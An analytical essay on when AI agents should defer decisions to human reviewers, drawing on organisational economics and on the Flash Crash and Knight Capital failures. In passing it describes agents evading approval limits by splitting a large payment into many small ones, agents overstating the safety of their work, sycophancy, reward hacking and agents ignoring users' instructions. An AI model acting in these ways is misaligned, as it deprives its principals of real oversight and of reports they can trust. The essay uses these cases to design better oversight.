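Suppose the online shop's agent wants to email a discount code to 5,000 customers. If there is a 5% chance that the code is wrong, and a wrong code would cost $2,000, the expected loss (the average over many such decisions) is $100. An owner who spots 90% of wrong codes would reduce that by $90. If checking takes three minutes of the owner's time, worth $2 a minute, and delays the email by 20 minutes, at 50 cents a minute in lost sales, the review costs $16. Since the review would save more than it costs, the agent should ask the owner to check the code before sending the email.

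In general, an agent should refer a decision to a person when

q × p × L > λ × a + w × t

On the left, p is the chance that the agent is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and q is the chance that a review catches the error. Together they give the loss a review is expected to prevent. On the right, a is the number of minutes the review takes, λ is the value of one of those minutes in its best other use, t is the length of the wait in minutes, and w is the loss from each minute of waiting.

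Foster (2026) describes the same trade-off in words in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, writing that escalation rules have to balance the delay and the drain on attention against the risk of letting the agent act alone.

The rule assumes that reviewers never stop a correct action, but sometimes they do. When an agent is right 98% of the time, a few needless refusals can do more harm than the errors a reviewer catches would have done. An owner with an overcautious reviewer should subtract the harm from needless refusals from the left side.

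The classic case for mission command fits the same rule. Suppose a captain has to protect a bridge, and losing it counts as 100 points. The enemy has appeared on the north road, and there is a 30% chance that the captain will make his stand in the wrong place. His general, miles away with an old report, might catch that mistake one time in ten, so asking him is worth 3 points. If a messenger needs two hours for the round trip and each hour of delay loses 10 points, asking loses 20. The captain should decide for himself, even though a great deal depends on the decision.

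With a radio, the captain waits only five minutes and loses less than one point. The general can also question him about the road and so might catch three mistakes in ten, which makes asking worth 9 points. Fog and slow messages no longer justify delegation. The captain should ask unless the general's attention is worth more than about 8 points elsewhere, which it may be if ten other companies are calling him. McChrystal was in a similar position, with ten raids a night.

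An AI agent on a company network can already contact its principal. The principal can check the log, so q can be fairly high, and half-finished work can usually wait with little harm. The main reason not to ask is therefore the demand on the principal's attention, λ × a. Even a long wait is often due to scarce attention, because the agent's question is queued behind other agents' questions.

### Thirty reviews for a thousand actions

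Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000 actions an hour, and its one reviewer can check 30 of them, at two minutes each. Each action has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a review has an 80% chance of catching an error. These numbers are illustrative, and real error rates could be very different.

| Actions per hour | Loss from one error | Expected loss per hour | Expected saving from one review |
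|---|---|---|---|
| 940 | $20 | $376 | $0.32 |
| 50 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $16 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $320 |

Without review, the company can expect to lose $5,376 an hour. A reviewer who starts with the most expensive actions can check all ten $20,000 actions and 20 of the $1,000 ones, which prevents $3,520, or about 65%, of the loss. A reviewer who picks 30 actions at random prevents only about $129, because most of the picks are $20 actions.

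In the example, λ is $8 a minute, the amount a reviewer gives up by spending time on anything else, because the least valuable of the 30 reviews averts $16 of losses in two minutes. This can be far more than the reviewer's wage. A second reviewer, paid $60 an hour, could check the remaining 30 of the $1,000 actions and avert another $480 an hour. A third would have only $20 actions left to check and would avert $9.60 an hour. The company should therefore hire the second reviewer but not the third, and leave the 940 small actions to the agents, even though it can expect about 19 errors an hour among them.

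Reviewing the most costly actions first works here because every review takes the same time. When review times differ, the reviewer should rank actions by the loss averted per minute of attention. If each $20,000 action were a contract that took an hour to read, the reviewer could use that hour to avert $320 by reading one contract or $480 by checking thirty $1,000 actions.

The idea that attention is scarce is much older than AI agents. Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The Conversable Economist blog post *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) uses the line to show that people were worrying about overload decades ago. Simon's lesson for designing organisations was that a new department or computer system saves other people's attention only if it takes in more information than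 it gives out. Little (2025), in *Information and Attention*, sums this up as "Listen and Think More, Talk Less".

An agent passes Simon's test if it reads 200 customer emails and asks the owner two short questions, but not if it turns a one-line request into a 20-page report for the owner to check, however good the report is. The test also applies to how an agent refers decisions to the owner. If the agent states what it wants to do, how much is at stake and what it is unsure of, the owner may need one minute instead of ten, which makes more decisions worth referring.

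Agents can also do their work in a form that is easier to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes splitting a task that is hard to verify into smaller and smaller parts until each part can be checked, for instance with an automated test. This raises q and lowers a. But splitting can hide a mistake in how the parts fit together, and the paper warns that someone with bad intentions could divide a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces.

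An agent can also get around a limit on single actions by splitting a large action into smaller ones. For example, an agent that needs approval for a $20,000 payment could make a thousand $20 payments without asking.

### When the reviewer only signs

Referring every action to a person can prevent fewer losses than referring only the costliest ones. A reviewer who has to approve 1,000 actions an hour has 3.6 seconds for each. Reviews that short would have to catch about 65% of all errors to prevent as much loss as 30 careful reviews of the costliest actions. If they caught 5%, they would prevent $269 in losses an hour, compared with $3,520 for the careful reviews.

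Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the superior finds out, she chooses the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a project she picked blindly could be much worse. An overloaded superior learns little about each project, so her subordinate makes most of the decisions even though she keeps the right to decide.

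In an illustrative example, a superior's best project is worth 100 to her, and her subordinate's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. If she has a 50% chance of learning enough to choose and he has a 60% chance, she can expect 50 from her own choices and 24 from his proposals, or 74 in all. If overload reduces her chance to 10%, the total falls to about 53.

However, Aghion and Tirole expect the subordinate to work harder when his superior is less likely to overrule him. If his chance of finding a good project rises to 90%, her total recovers to about 75, and she saves herself a lot of work. They conclude that the best-run organisations always operate with some overload, because a busy superior can credibly promise not to interfere.

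An employee may stop preparing proposals if his boss keeps rejecting them, so a boss who is too busy to check everything may get more effort from him. This benefit probably doesn't carry over to AI agents, because a model has no obvious reason to search less carefully when its user checks a lot. An overloaded user would lose control without getting extra effort in return.

A signature without a real check can also do harm. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting human experts into a chain of delegation merely to absorb the blame when they have no meaningful control over the result. Under the referral rule, a review with q close to zero has almost no value, however large the loss. A company that cannot give its reviewer time to judge a $20,000 action should find more time or not let agents take it, because a signature alone only makes the action look safer.

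Aghion and Tirole would also demand a higher return from projects that take a lot of headquarters' attention, because ordinary accounts leave that attention out. If attention is valued at $8 a minute, an agent's task that needs 15 minutes of review should bring in at least $120 more than it costs to run. Some tasks that look almost free because the agent is cheap would not meet that threshold.

### Volatile decisions and routine ones

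When attention is scarce, it makes sense to delegate decisions that are routine or easy to undo, because checking them prevents little harm. Fog is instead a reason to delegate decisions whose circumstances change quickly, because a superior's information is out of date and waiting does harm.

Moltke gave his army commanders broad directives and left them some of the most important decisions of the war, because he was too far away to make them well. An owner who is short of attention should do nearly the reverse, keeping the few decisions that could ruin the business and leaving hundreds of small ones to AI agents.

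In many companies, production workers tend to learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rare or hard ones to specialists, which managers call management by exception. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) shows why this can be efficient. The specialists' knowledge is expensive, so the company saves it for problems that need it. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of later work, reports that the early evidence supported many of the theory's main predictions, though that evidence came from organisations of people.

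Management by exception refers unusual problems, while the referral rule takes account of how much a mistake would cost. A customer's odd question about a $5 voucher would go to Garicano's specialists, even though a wrong answer would cost little. The referral rule would instead send the owner the monthly payment to the shop's largest supplier, which is routine but expensive to get wrong. The two approaches often agree for a person at a workbench, because hard problems are the ones a worker is likely to get wrong. The size of the loss matters much more with an agent that can pay any bill as easily as it answers an email.

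Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks mostly by what is at stake. They would give agents standing permission for routine work that is low-stakes and easy to reverse. In fields such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, an agent would get permission only for the task at hand, with a person's approval where appropriate. They also describe a "complexity floor", below which tasks are so short, safe and predictable that the overhead of formal checks would exceed the task's value. They did not test their proposed framework, but these recommendations follow from the referral rule under a wide range of numbers.

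One of their recommendations seems to contradict Moltke, who treated uncertainty as a reason to leave decisions to subordinates. For very uncertain situations, they want agents to call on a person as problems arise, instead of at checkpoints fixed beforehand. The two cases differ in who is uncertain. Moltke did not know what was happening at the front, which lowered q. An agent in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to be wrong, which raises p, but its principal may still understand the situation well. Asking achieves little if the principal is just as uncertain as the agent.

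The hardest decisions are both urgent and serious. Suppose that at two in the morning, an agent sees what looks like an intruder copying customer records and considers taking the whole shop offline. If there is no intruder, the shutdown would needlessly lose $20,000 in sales. If the chance of a false alarm is 20% and the owner would catch the mistake four times in five, asking first is worth $3,200 on average. But if the owner will be asleep for six more hours and delay costs an average of $100 a minute, waiting would cost $36,000, so the agent should act without asking.

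If a colleague on night duty can answer in five minutes, waiting costs only $500, and the agent should ask. The colleague may answer hastily, since Aghion and Tirole find that the more urgent a decision is, the more likely a superior is to approve it without checking it properly. Even so, asking would be worthwhile if the colleague caught more than one mistake in eight, ignoring the value of the colleague's few minutes.

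The agent may also be able to take a smaller step, such as disconnecting one computer. If doing that by mistake costs $200, asking first is worth $32, and the agent should go ahead even when the colleague is awake. With the intruder shut out, it can then ask whether to close the shop.

The contrast between the two rationales holds for many decisions, but it is one of emphasis. A price check on a fast-moving product is both volatile and routine, so under either rationale the agent should handle it. Signing a five-year lease is neither, so under either rationale the agent should ask. The rationales differ on choosing a file name, which scarce attention is a reason to delegate and fog is not. They also differ on the intruder, where whether to delegate depends on how soon someone can answer.

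Even a reversible action may never be reversed. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without approval and the superior can stop the project later, at a cost. She will do so only if the harm exceeds that cost. If rewriting a clumsy product description takes $50 of the owner's time and the description loses $10 in sales, he will sensibly leave it alone. For an action that someone can undo, L is the cost of undoing it plus the harm done before anyone notices. If nobody ever looks, L is the whole harm, as it is for an irreversible action.

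### What if nobody knows the risks?

Nobody can measure p and L exactly for every action an agent might take. Current AI models are also a poor source of estimates, since Tomašev and colleagues note that they tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. (An agent might also have reasons to present its own work as safer than it is, which is a separate problem.)

A rough estimate of the agent's error rate is often enough to decide whether to review an action. Suppose a review costs $16 in attention and catches 80% of errors. If a mistake would cost $20,000, review is worthwhile as long as the agent errs more than once in 1,000 times. If a mistake would cost $20, review breaks even only if the agent is wrong every time, and an owner who believed that would stop using the agent. A careful estimate is needed only for actions in between, such as those where a mistake would cost $1,000 and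 review breaks even at an error rate of 2%.

If an agent is equally likely to err on every action, the owner can decide what to review first without knowing the error probability p, because doubling p doubles the value of every review and leaves their order unchanged. The order changes when an agent is much better at some kinds of work than at others. An agent that makes large payments almost perfectly but often misjudges refunds should have more of its refunds reviewed, even though each refund is smaller.

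The company can learn about such differences by setting aside a few reviews to check for them. If the reviewer in the example uses three of the 30 hourly reviews to check randomly chosen $20 actions, the company prevents about $47 less in losses each hour but gets 120 checks over a 40-hour week. The reviewer would find about two errors in those checks if the error rate were 2% and about 29 if it had risen to 30%, so the rise would be easy to notice.

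An unknown L is a more serious difficulty. Suppose one of the 940 small actions each hour could in fact cost $100,000, because it changes a setting that the whole payment system relies on. The expected loss would rise by about $2,000 an hour, and a reviewer who starts with the actions that look most costly would never check that action. Random checks wouldn't help much, because they would rarely pick it, and it might look harmless when they did.

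Here it is better to limit the loss than to estimate it, for instance by capping the agent's daily spending or having it work on a copy of the payment system. Foster argues for putting the most important limits in a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent, to block unsafe actions whatever the agent decides. The owner then has to get the limit right but doesn't have to predict everything the agent might do within it. Foster also wants agents to prefer reversible actions when unsure, and to require stronger justification for irreversible ones.

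The sum is the wrong test for some decisions. The UN representative at Bihac may have been no better than the pilots at judging the effects of an air strike, but the decision was his to make. A patient may also want to choose a treatment even if an agent would choose equally well. Tomašev and colleagues want mandatory checks for some kinds of task, such as financial transactions and handling health data, so that companies cannot skip the checks to save money. An owner should decide which decisions are in this group before applying the rule to the rest.

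### What if copies of an agent err together?

The worked example assumes that errors are independent, so the 940 small actions cost the company about $376 in most hours. But copies of the same model working from the same instructions may all misread them in the same way. They might then all be right for 49 hours and all wrong in the fiftieth, when the company would lose $18,800, although the average loss would still be $376 an hour.

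The rule needs adjusting even though the average is unchanged, because the 940 actions now depend on a single decision about how to read the instructions. Each action alone would have looked too small to refer, but if a reviewer can check that decision before the agents begin, the review is worth about $301, nearly as much as checking a $20,000 action.

Random checks are also more valuable when all copies of an agent make the same error, because a reviewer who looks at any copy's work has an 80% chance of noticing the error and can then stop the others. For isolated errors, it works better to first check the actions that could do the most harm. Real agents probably make both kinds of error, which is another reason to keep the three random checks an hour.

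The problem can extend beyond one company. Tomašev and colleagues warn that heavy dependence on a few AI models or safety-training methods, which they call "cognitive monoculture", could lead to failures that spread between systems, and even to market crashes. A shop owner who applies the referral rule would count only the shop's own losses. If ten thousand shops use the same model and each delegates the same small decision, every owner may be acting sensibly while together they take a risk that none of them has reviewed.

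Averages are also a poor guide to losses that a company could not survive. If all 1,000 actions in the example went wrong in the same hour, the company would lose $268,800. A large company could absorb that, but a small one might have to close. A small company should therefore cap the total its agents can lose, even if the cap sometimes stops work that would have turned out fine.

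## Do AI agents have local knowledge that people lack?

The fourth condition behind the classic argument for mission command is that the subordinate on the spot sees more than the superior, as Fransecky did in the Swiepwald. An AI agent that has just read a whole program or case file may be in a similar position. Faster messages would not remove this advantage, because the owner would still have to understand them. Local knowledge is a reason to delegate even when communications are perfect. However, an owner can catch an agent's mistakes only by knowing enough about the task to recognise them.

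### Specific and general knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that nobody can gather all the knowledge an economy uses. A panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but almost everyone knows something useful about particular times and places that others don't. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling empty space on tramp steamers (cargo ships without a fixed route) and has to know which ship is leaving half-empty, and when.

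A planning office would work from statistics, which leave out such details. Knowing that ships in a region are 60% full on average doesn't help anyone find room for 20 tons on Tuesday. Hayek concluded that planners have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", especially when circumstances change quickly.

*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) restates the argument by distinguishing specific knowledge, which is hard to transfer from one person to another, from general knowledge, which is easy to transfer. A price is general knowledge, while a machine operator's familiarity with the quirks of one machine is specific. An organisation can either move the knowledge to whoever makes the decision or let whoever has the knowledge decide. The case for letting them decide is stronger when the knowledge is more specific.

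Jensen and Meckling use "transfer" to mean that the recipient understands the knowledge well enough to act on it. Buying a physics textbook does not transfer physics to the buyer. They also point out that people rarely know in advance which fact will matter. After a machine breaks down, it may be obvious that one sentence about a quirk would have prevented the breakdown. But to be sure of passing on that sentence beforehand, the operator would have had to explain everything about the machine.

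### An agent that has read the files

Suppose an agent reads 400 program files, containing 200,000 words, to find out why an online shop's payments are failing. Software can copy those files and the agent's log to the owner in seconds. At 250 words a minute, the owner would need more than 13 hours to read the files, and probably much longer to understand them. So the knowledge is still specific in Jensen and Meckling's sense, even though it is easy to send.

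The agent's knowledge is specific, or hard to transfer, only when the recipient is a person. A second agent could read the same files about as quickly as the first. A machine operator may have a feel for the machine that no explanation would convey, whereas the agent learned about this program from files the owner already has. The owner mainly lacks the time and skill to absorb them. For AI agents, the argument from local knowledge is therefore largely another form of the argument from scarce attention. Under the referral rule, scarce attention makes reviews slower and less likely to catch errors.

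How much work it takes to pass an agent's knowledge to a person also depends on what the agent claims. If it reports that payments fail because one line of code uses an expired password, the owner can check that line in a minute, even though the agent had to search 400 files to find it. But if it reports that nothing else uses the password, someone has to search all the files again to be sure. A lawyer can quickly read a damaging letter that an agent found in a 6,000-page case file, but can't quickly confirm that the file contains no others.

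Local knowledge is thus a weak reason to delegate a decision that depends on one fact the agent can point to, but a much stronger one when the decision depends on how hundreds of details fit together.

An agent may also know less than it appears to. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often miss some of the files they are asked to review. Before relying on an agent's superior knowledge, the owner should have software check the log to see whether the agent opened every file.

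### Delegate, or ask for a report?

An owner, or principal, who knows less than the agent could ask it for a report and then decide, or could delegate the decision. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares the two options. An agent whose aims differ from the principal's may distort its report, so the principal loses information by asking. Foerster and Habermacher, summarizing Dessein's argument, describe delegation as a loss of control. Dessein finds that the principal should delegate unless the conflict of aims is large compared with the principal's own uncertainty.

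Suppose the shop has to decide how many pairs of shoes to order. The best order, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, in thousands of pairs. The agent knows x from studying the sales records, but it is biased towards ordering 100 pairs too many (0.1), perhaps because its training put too much weight on not running out. The formulas for this standard case come from Ottaviani (2000), *The Economics of Advice*, a paper about financial advisers who earn commission.

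The loss is the square of the error, so an order that is twice as far off has four times the loss. To put this in money, suppose an error of 1,000 pairs costs $10,000.

If the owner delegates, the agent orders x + 0.1 every time, and the loss is 0.1² = 0.01, or $100. If the owner decides without knowing x, the best order is 0.5, which is right on average but often far off. The expected loss is then 1/12, about 0.083, or $833.

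If the owner instead asks for a report and always orders the reported amount, the agent can get the order it prefers by reporting x + 0.1. The owner could subtract 0.1, but an agent that expects this will report x + 0.2. Because the agent can offset any correction it expects, the owner can't rely on an exact figure.

The owner can rely on a vaguer report, in which the agent says only whether x is "low" (below 0.3) or "high". The owner then orders the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If x is exactly 0.3, the agent's ideal order is 0.4, which is equally far from both of these orders, so it gains nothing by misreporting. If x is lower, it prefers the smaller order, and if x is higher, it prefers the larger one. With a bias of 0.1, if the report had more than two grades, the agent would gain by misreporting for some values of x.

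The expected loss comes from the width of the two ranges:

0.3 × (0.3² ÷ 12) + 0.7 × (0.7² ÷ 12) ≈ 0.031

| How the shop decides | Expected loss | In money |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides, with orders capped at 900 pairs | 0.009 | $87 |
| The agent decides freely | 0.010 | $100 |
| The owner decides after a report | 0.031 | $308 |
| The owner decides without a report | 0.083 | $833 |

The owner loses about three times as much by asking for a report as by delegating, because the report leaves out most of what the agent knows. In this example, delegating is better than asking whenever the report would contain any information. When the agent's bias is too large for any report to be useful, delegating is still better than deciding without information until the bias reaches about 0.29.

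The best arrangement in the table resembles mission command because the agent chooses within a limit. However, Ottaviani notes that the owner needs to know the agent's bias to set the right limit.

A principal can also try to reduce the agent's bias. *Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) lists training, screening and internal controls among the ways to do this. Halving the bias to 0.05 would cut the loss under delegation to a quarter, but the loss from asking for a report only by about half. Delegation therefore becomes a better option as an agent's bias shrinks.

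The agent's knowledge may also be faulty. If it works from the correct sales figure nine times in ten and from a random one otherwise, the loss under delegation rises to about 0.026, even when the agent allows for this risk in choosing the order. More of that loss comes from bad information than from bias. Ottaviani finds that delegation still beats asking for an informative report, which would be based on the same bad information.

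### How well does this fit AI agents?

Dessein assumes an agent that predicts how the principal will use its report and distorts the report accordingly. A manager who wants a bigger budget may do this, but an AI agent might not. If a model always reports x + 0.1, an owner who knows this can subtract 0.1 and lose nothing, while one who doesn't will order 100 pairs too many, just as under delegation. Either way, the only disadvantage of asking rather than delegating is the time it takes. Dessein's result therefore supports delegating to an AI agent less than it supports delegating to an ambitious manager.

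An AI system's reports can be unreliable even when it has no plan to mislead. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes unstructured conversation with an AI system, in which the user demands few sources or checks, as prone to "cheap talk". Economists use that term for claims that the speaker gives up nothing to make. The paper links the problem to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well in training without doing what the developers intended).

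Later work has also found limits to the case for delegation. Deimen and Szalay (2017) find that when the expert's information is not fixed beforehand, asking for a report is better than delegating for some problems. This is relevant to AI agents because they often choose which files to open. *Informational control and organizational design* finds that Dessein's result reverses if the principal can limit how precise the expert's information is.

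*Accept or Reject* studies yes-or-no decisions and finds that a principal with no information of their own gets the same outcome from useful advice as from delegation. Approving an agent's action is also a yes-or-no decision, so an owner who knows only what the agent's request contains may gain little from having to approve it.

Dessein goes further and finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. That is probably bad advice for users of AI agents, because Dessein's agent is perfectly informed and makes mistakes only from bias. A shop owner may also need to stop an agent that has misread its instructions.

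Logs also let the owner check a report. In *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course at MIT, Wolitzky distinguishes cheap talk from verifiable information, where the facts restrict which messages an agent can send. If the owner can confirm x from the sales records, the only loss is the time this takes. At $2 a minute, a ten-minute check costs $20, much less than the $100 lost by delegating. A two-hour check costs $240, so the owner should delegate. The choice again depends on how much it costs for a person to absorb what the agent knows.

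A report can pass every check and still mislead. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority over a decision even if managers sign it off. For example, the agent might offer the owner three possible orders, all with accurate costs but all too large. An owner who knows that the agent had last year's figures for returned shoes can at least ask why the report doesn't mention them.

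### When nobody knows the bias

Dessein's model also assumes that the principal knows how biased the agent is. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider this unrealistic for AI systems. An agent may have a bias that its owner would never think to look for. For example, *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal AI agents that recommend more expensive options to people they infer are wealthy, even when the user has told them not to.

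Suppose the shop's agent is equally likely to order 100 pairs too many or 100 too few, and the owner doesn't know which. Delegation still loses 0.01 on average. But the owner no longer knows which way to correct a report, so the owner does best to follow it within limits, and the agent gains little by exaggerating. In Ottaviani's analysis, asking for a report now does slightly better than unrestricted delegation, with a loss of about 0.009. Delegation with both a minimum and a maximum order does equally well.

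Uncertainty about the size of the bias costs more than a known bias of the same average size. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent has no bias and a 20% chance that it orders 500 pairs too many. Its average bias is still 100 pairs, but because the loss grows with the square of the error, the expected loss is 0.05, or $500, which is five times the loss from a known bias of 100 pairs. This is a good reason to limit a new agent's orders, even if the agent probably has no bias.

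Herrmann and colleagues conclude that a principal should let an agent make all kinds of decisions only if the agent is almost perfectly aligned. For particular kinds of decision, a moderately misaligned agent may still be the better choice if it is accurate enough. They also warn that a more capable agent may face decisions the principal would never have had to make, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. An agent's success at ordering shoes is therefore weak evidence that it should negotiate with suppliers.

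### What the principal knows

The discussion so far has placed all the useful knowledge with the agent, but Jensen and Meckling stress that specific knowledge exists at every level of an organisation. For example, a machine operator knows the machine, while the chief executive may know best what threatens the firm.

Suppose the shop's agent reviews three years of delivery records and proposes dropping the slowest supplier, which was late with 31 of its last 40 deliveries. The owner remembers that this supplier gave the shop credit when no bank would, and that the shop may need its help again. The owner could explain this in one sentence but had no reason to mention it before the agent made its proposal.

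Like the machine operator, the owner can't list everything that might matter about every supplier and customer, because the list would be far too long. But when the owner sees a proposal to drop the supplier, the relevant fact comes to mind at once. So by briefly reviewing the agent's proposal, the owner can supply knowledge that even long instructions would have missed.

Some of this knowledge is worth writing down. Jensen and Meckling give two examples of how technology changes who should decide. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used computers to send detailed information from its shops to headquarters, which directed the shops almost hour by hour. The department store chain J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who chose what to stock based on local tastes. Like J.C. Penney, an owner who gives the agent a page about important customers and the returns policy can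 then delegate more.

### A view across many agents

Hayek recognised that the man on the spot also needs to know something about the wider economy, and he thought prices provided most of that information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without having to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

A company's agents may not have anything like a price to guide them. Suppose 40 agents are handling complaints, and each offers five customers a replacement pair of the same shoe. Together they have promised 200 pairs, but the shop has only 50. Each offer was sensible by itself. Requiring every agent to check a live stock count would prevent the mistake without anyone having to approve each offer.

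*When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) finds that decentralisation can be better than centralisation even when coordination is extremely important. In its model, a greater need to coordinate improves communication between divisions but worsens their communication with headquarters. However, the model concerns self-interested human managers, and the Hugging Face attack showed what can go wrong when AI agents coordinate freely.

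A stock count also cannot help with a problem nobody expected. Suppose 30 agents each hear from one customer that a shoe caused a rash. One complaint may just seem odd, but 30 suggest that the shoe is unsafe. Software or another agent could spot the pattern by searching all the logs, so this doesn't require a person. But the decision to recall the shoe depends on how much risk to customers the owner will accept and what the shop can afford.

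### Who should decide what?

Agents' local knowledge is a reason to let them make decisions about method that depend on a large amount of material, such as which part of a program to fix, which documents in a case file to examine first, or how many shoes to order within a limit. The owner can judge most of these decisions better by their results than by reading what the agent read. When a mistake could be very serious, the reviewer should be someone who can understand the technical details, even if that person isn't the owner.

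The principal should decide what the work is for, when to make exceptions for particular people, and which risks to take with the whole business. An agent can prepare these decisions, but it can't know from the files alone what the principal would want after seeing the options.

Many decisions need knowledge from both the agent and the owner. Jensen and Meckling distinguish the right to propose and carry out a decision from the right to approve it and monitor the result. For example, the agent could propose dropping a late supplier and do the paperwork, while the owner keeps the right to refuse.

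Sometimes neither the agent nor the owner has the relevant knowledge. If the shop is considering a kind of shoe it has never sold, the sales records won't show how many to order, and the owner may have no better idea. The agent could order 20 pairs and see how they sell.

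## What do trading halts and speed bumps teach about fast machines?

Stock markets have limited automated trading for decades, because computers can buy and sell faster than anyone can follow. Their experience suggests that owners of AI agents should start with limits that software checks before an action takes effect. Markets also use circuit breakers, which halt activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit. These have probably helped, but mainly because traders use the break to come back with new orders. When a company halts its own agents, nothing improves until somebody finds out what went wrong.

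### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff at two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the causes in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The trouble started in E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

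Traders were already nervous about European government debt, and many had withdrawn. Outstanding orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used a program designed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

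But high volume did not mean many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon sold them on. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, the program will sell 4,500 a minute, even though no new buyers have appeared.

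Between 2:41 and 2:45, the E-mini price fell about 3%. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Then, in 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but could not complete a trade (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose nearly 4% in the next three minutes, according to figures that Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's parent company, gave the US Senate.

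CME Group (2010), the exchange company, credited the pause in trading with giving traders time to supply the missing orders. This explanation is plausible, but one recovery cannot show what would have happened without the pause, since the low price might have attracted buyers anyway. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price ahead of slower traders. They also recommend short pauses, each followed by an auction that collects everyone's orders before trading restarts.

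The five-second pause had no effect on the fund's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. The pause helped because other traders responded to it.

In individual shares, automatic pauses made things worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to pause after a large price move, and those systems paused at about 2:45. Staff then had to work out whether their data was faulty, how much risk they had taken on, and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. Many firms reduced the amount they offered to trade, and a significant number withdrew completely.

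Customers' orders to sell at any price kept arriving. Some could be filled only at "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny that firms post because they are required to quote a price. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The futures pause had stopped both buyers and sellers, whereas each firm's private pause protected that firm but left fewer buyers for everyone else.

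### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a faulty software installation. The SEC's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The fault was in Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the router. In 2005 its engineers moved the code that counted shares to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

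In July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced four million trades in 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its losses averaged more than $10 million per minute of the failure.

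Staff had several chances to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. Staff had to know the limit themselves, because the monitoring screen did not display it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. Knight was taking on about $2.5 million of unwanted positions per second on average, so a limit that blocked further orders would have ended the episode within about a second.

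Engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, which turned on Power Peg there as well. Disconnecting the router first and looking for the cause afterwards would have been better, but Knight had no procedure for when staff should do so.

Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the real market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders too.

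### Limits, bands and delays

Brokers apply pre-trade limits to an order before it reaches an exchange. Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, brokers with direct market access must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that appear to be duplicates or to have the wrong price or size. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

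Most of the rule already applied to Knight by July 2011. Knight's compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router failed. FIA (2024), a trade association for the futures industry, writes that controls on automated trading, "when they were used, have proven effective". This is not an independent judgement, because its members run many of these controls. Knight's case shows why the qualifier "when they were used" is needed.

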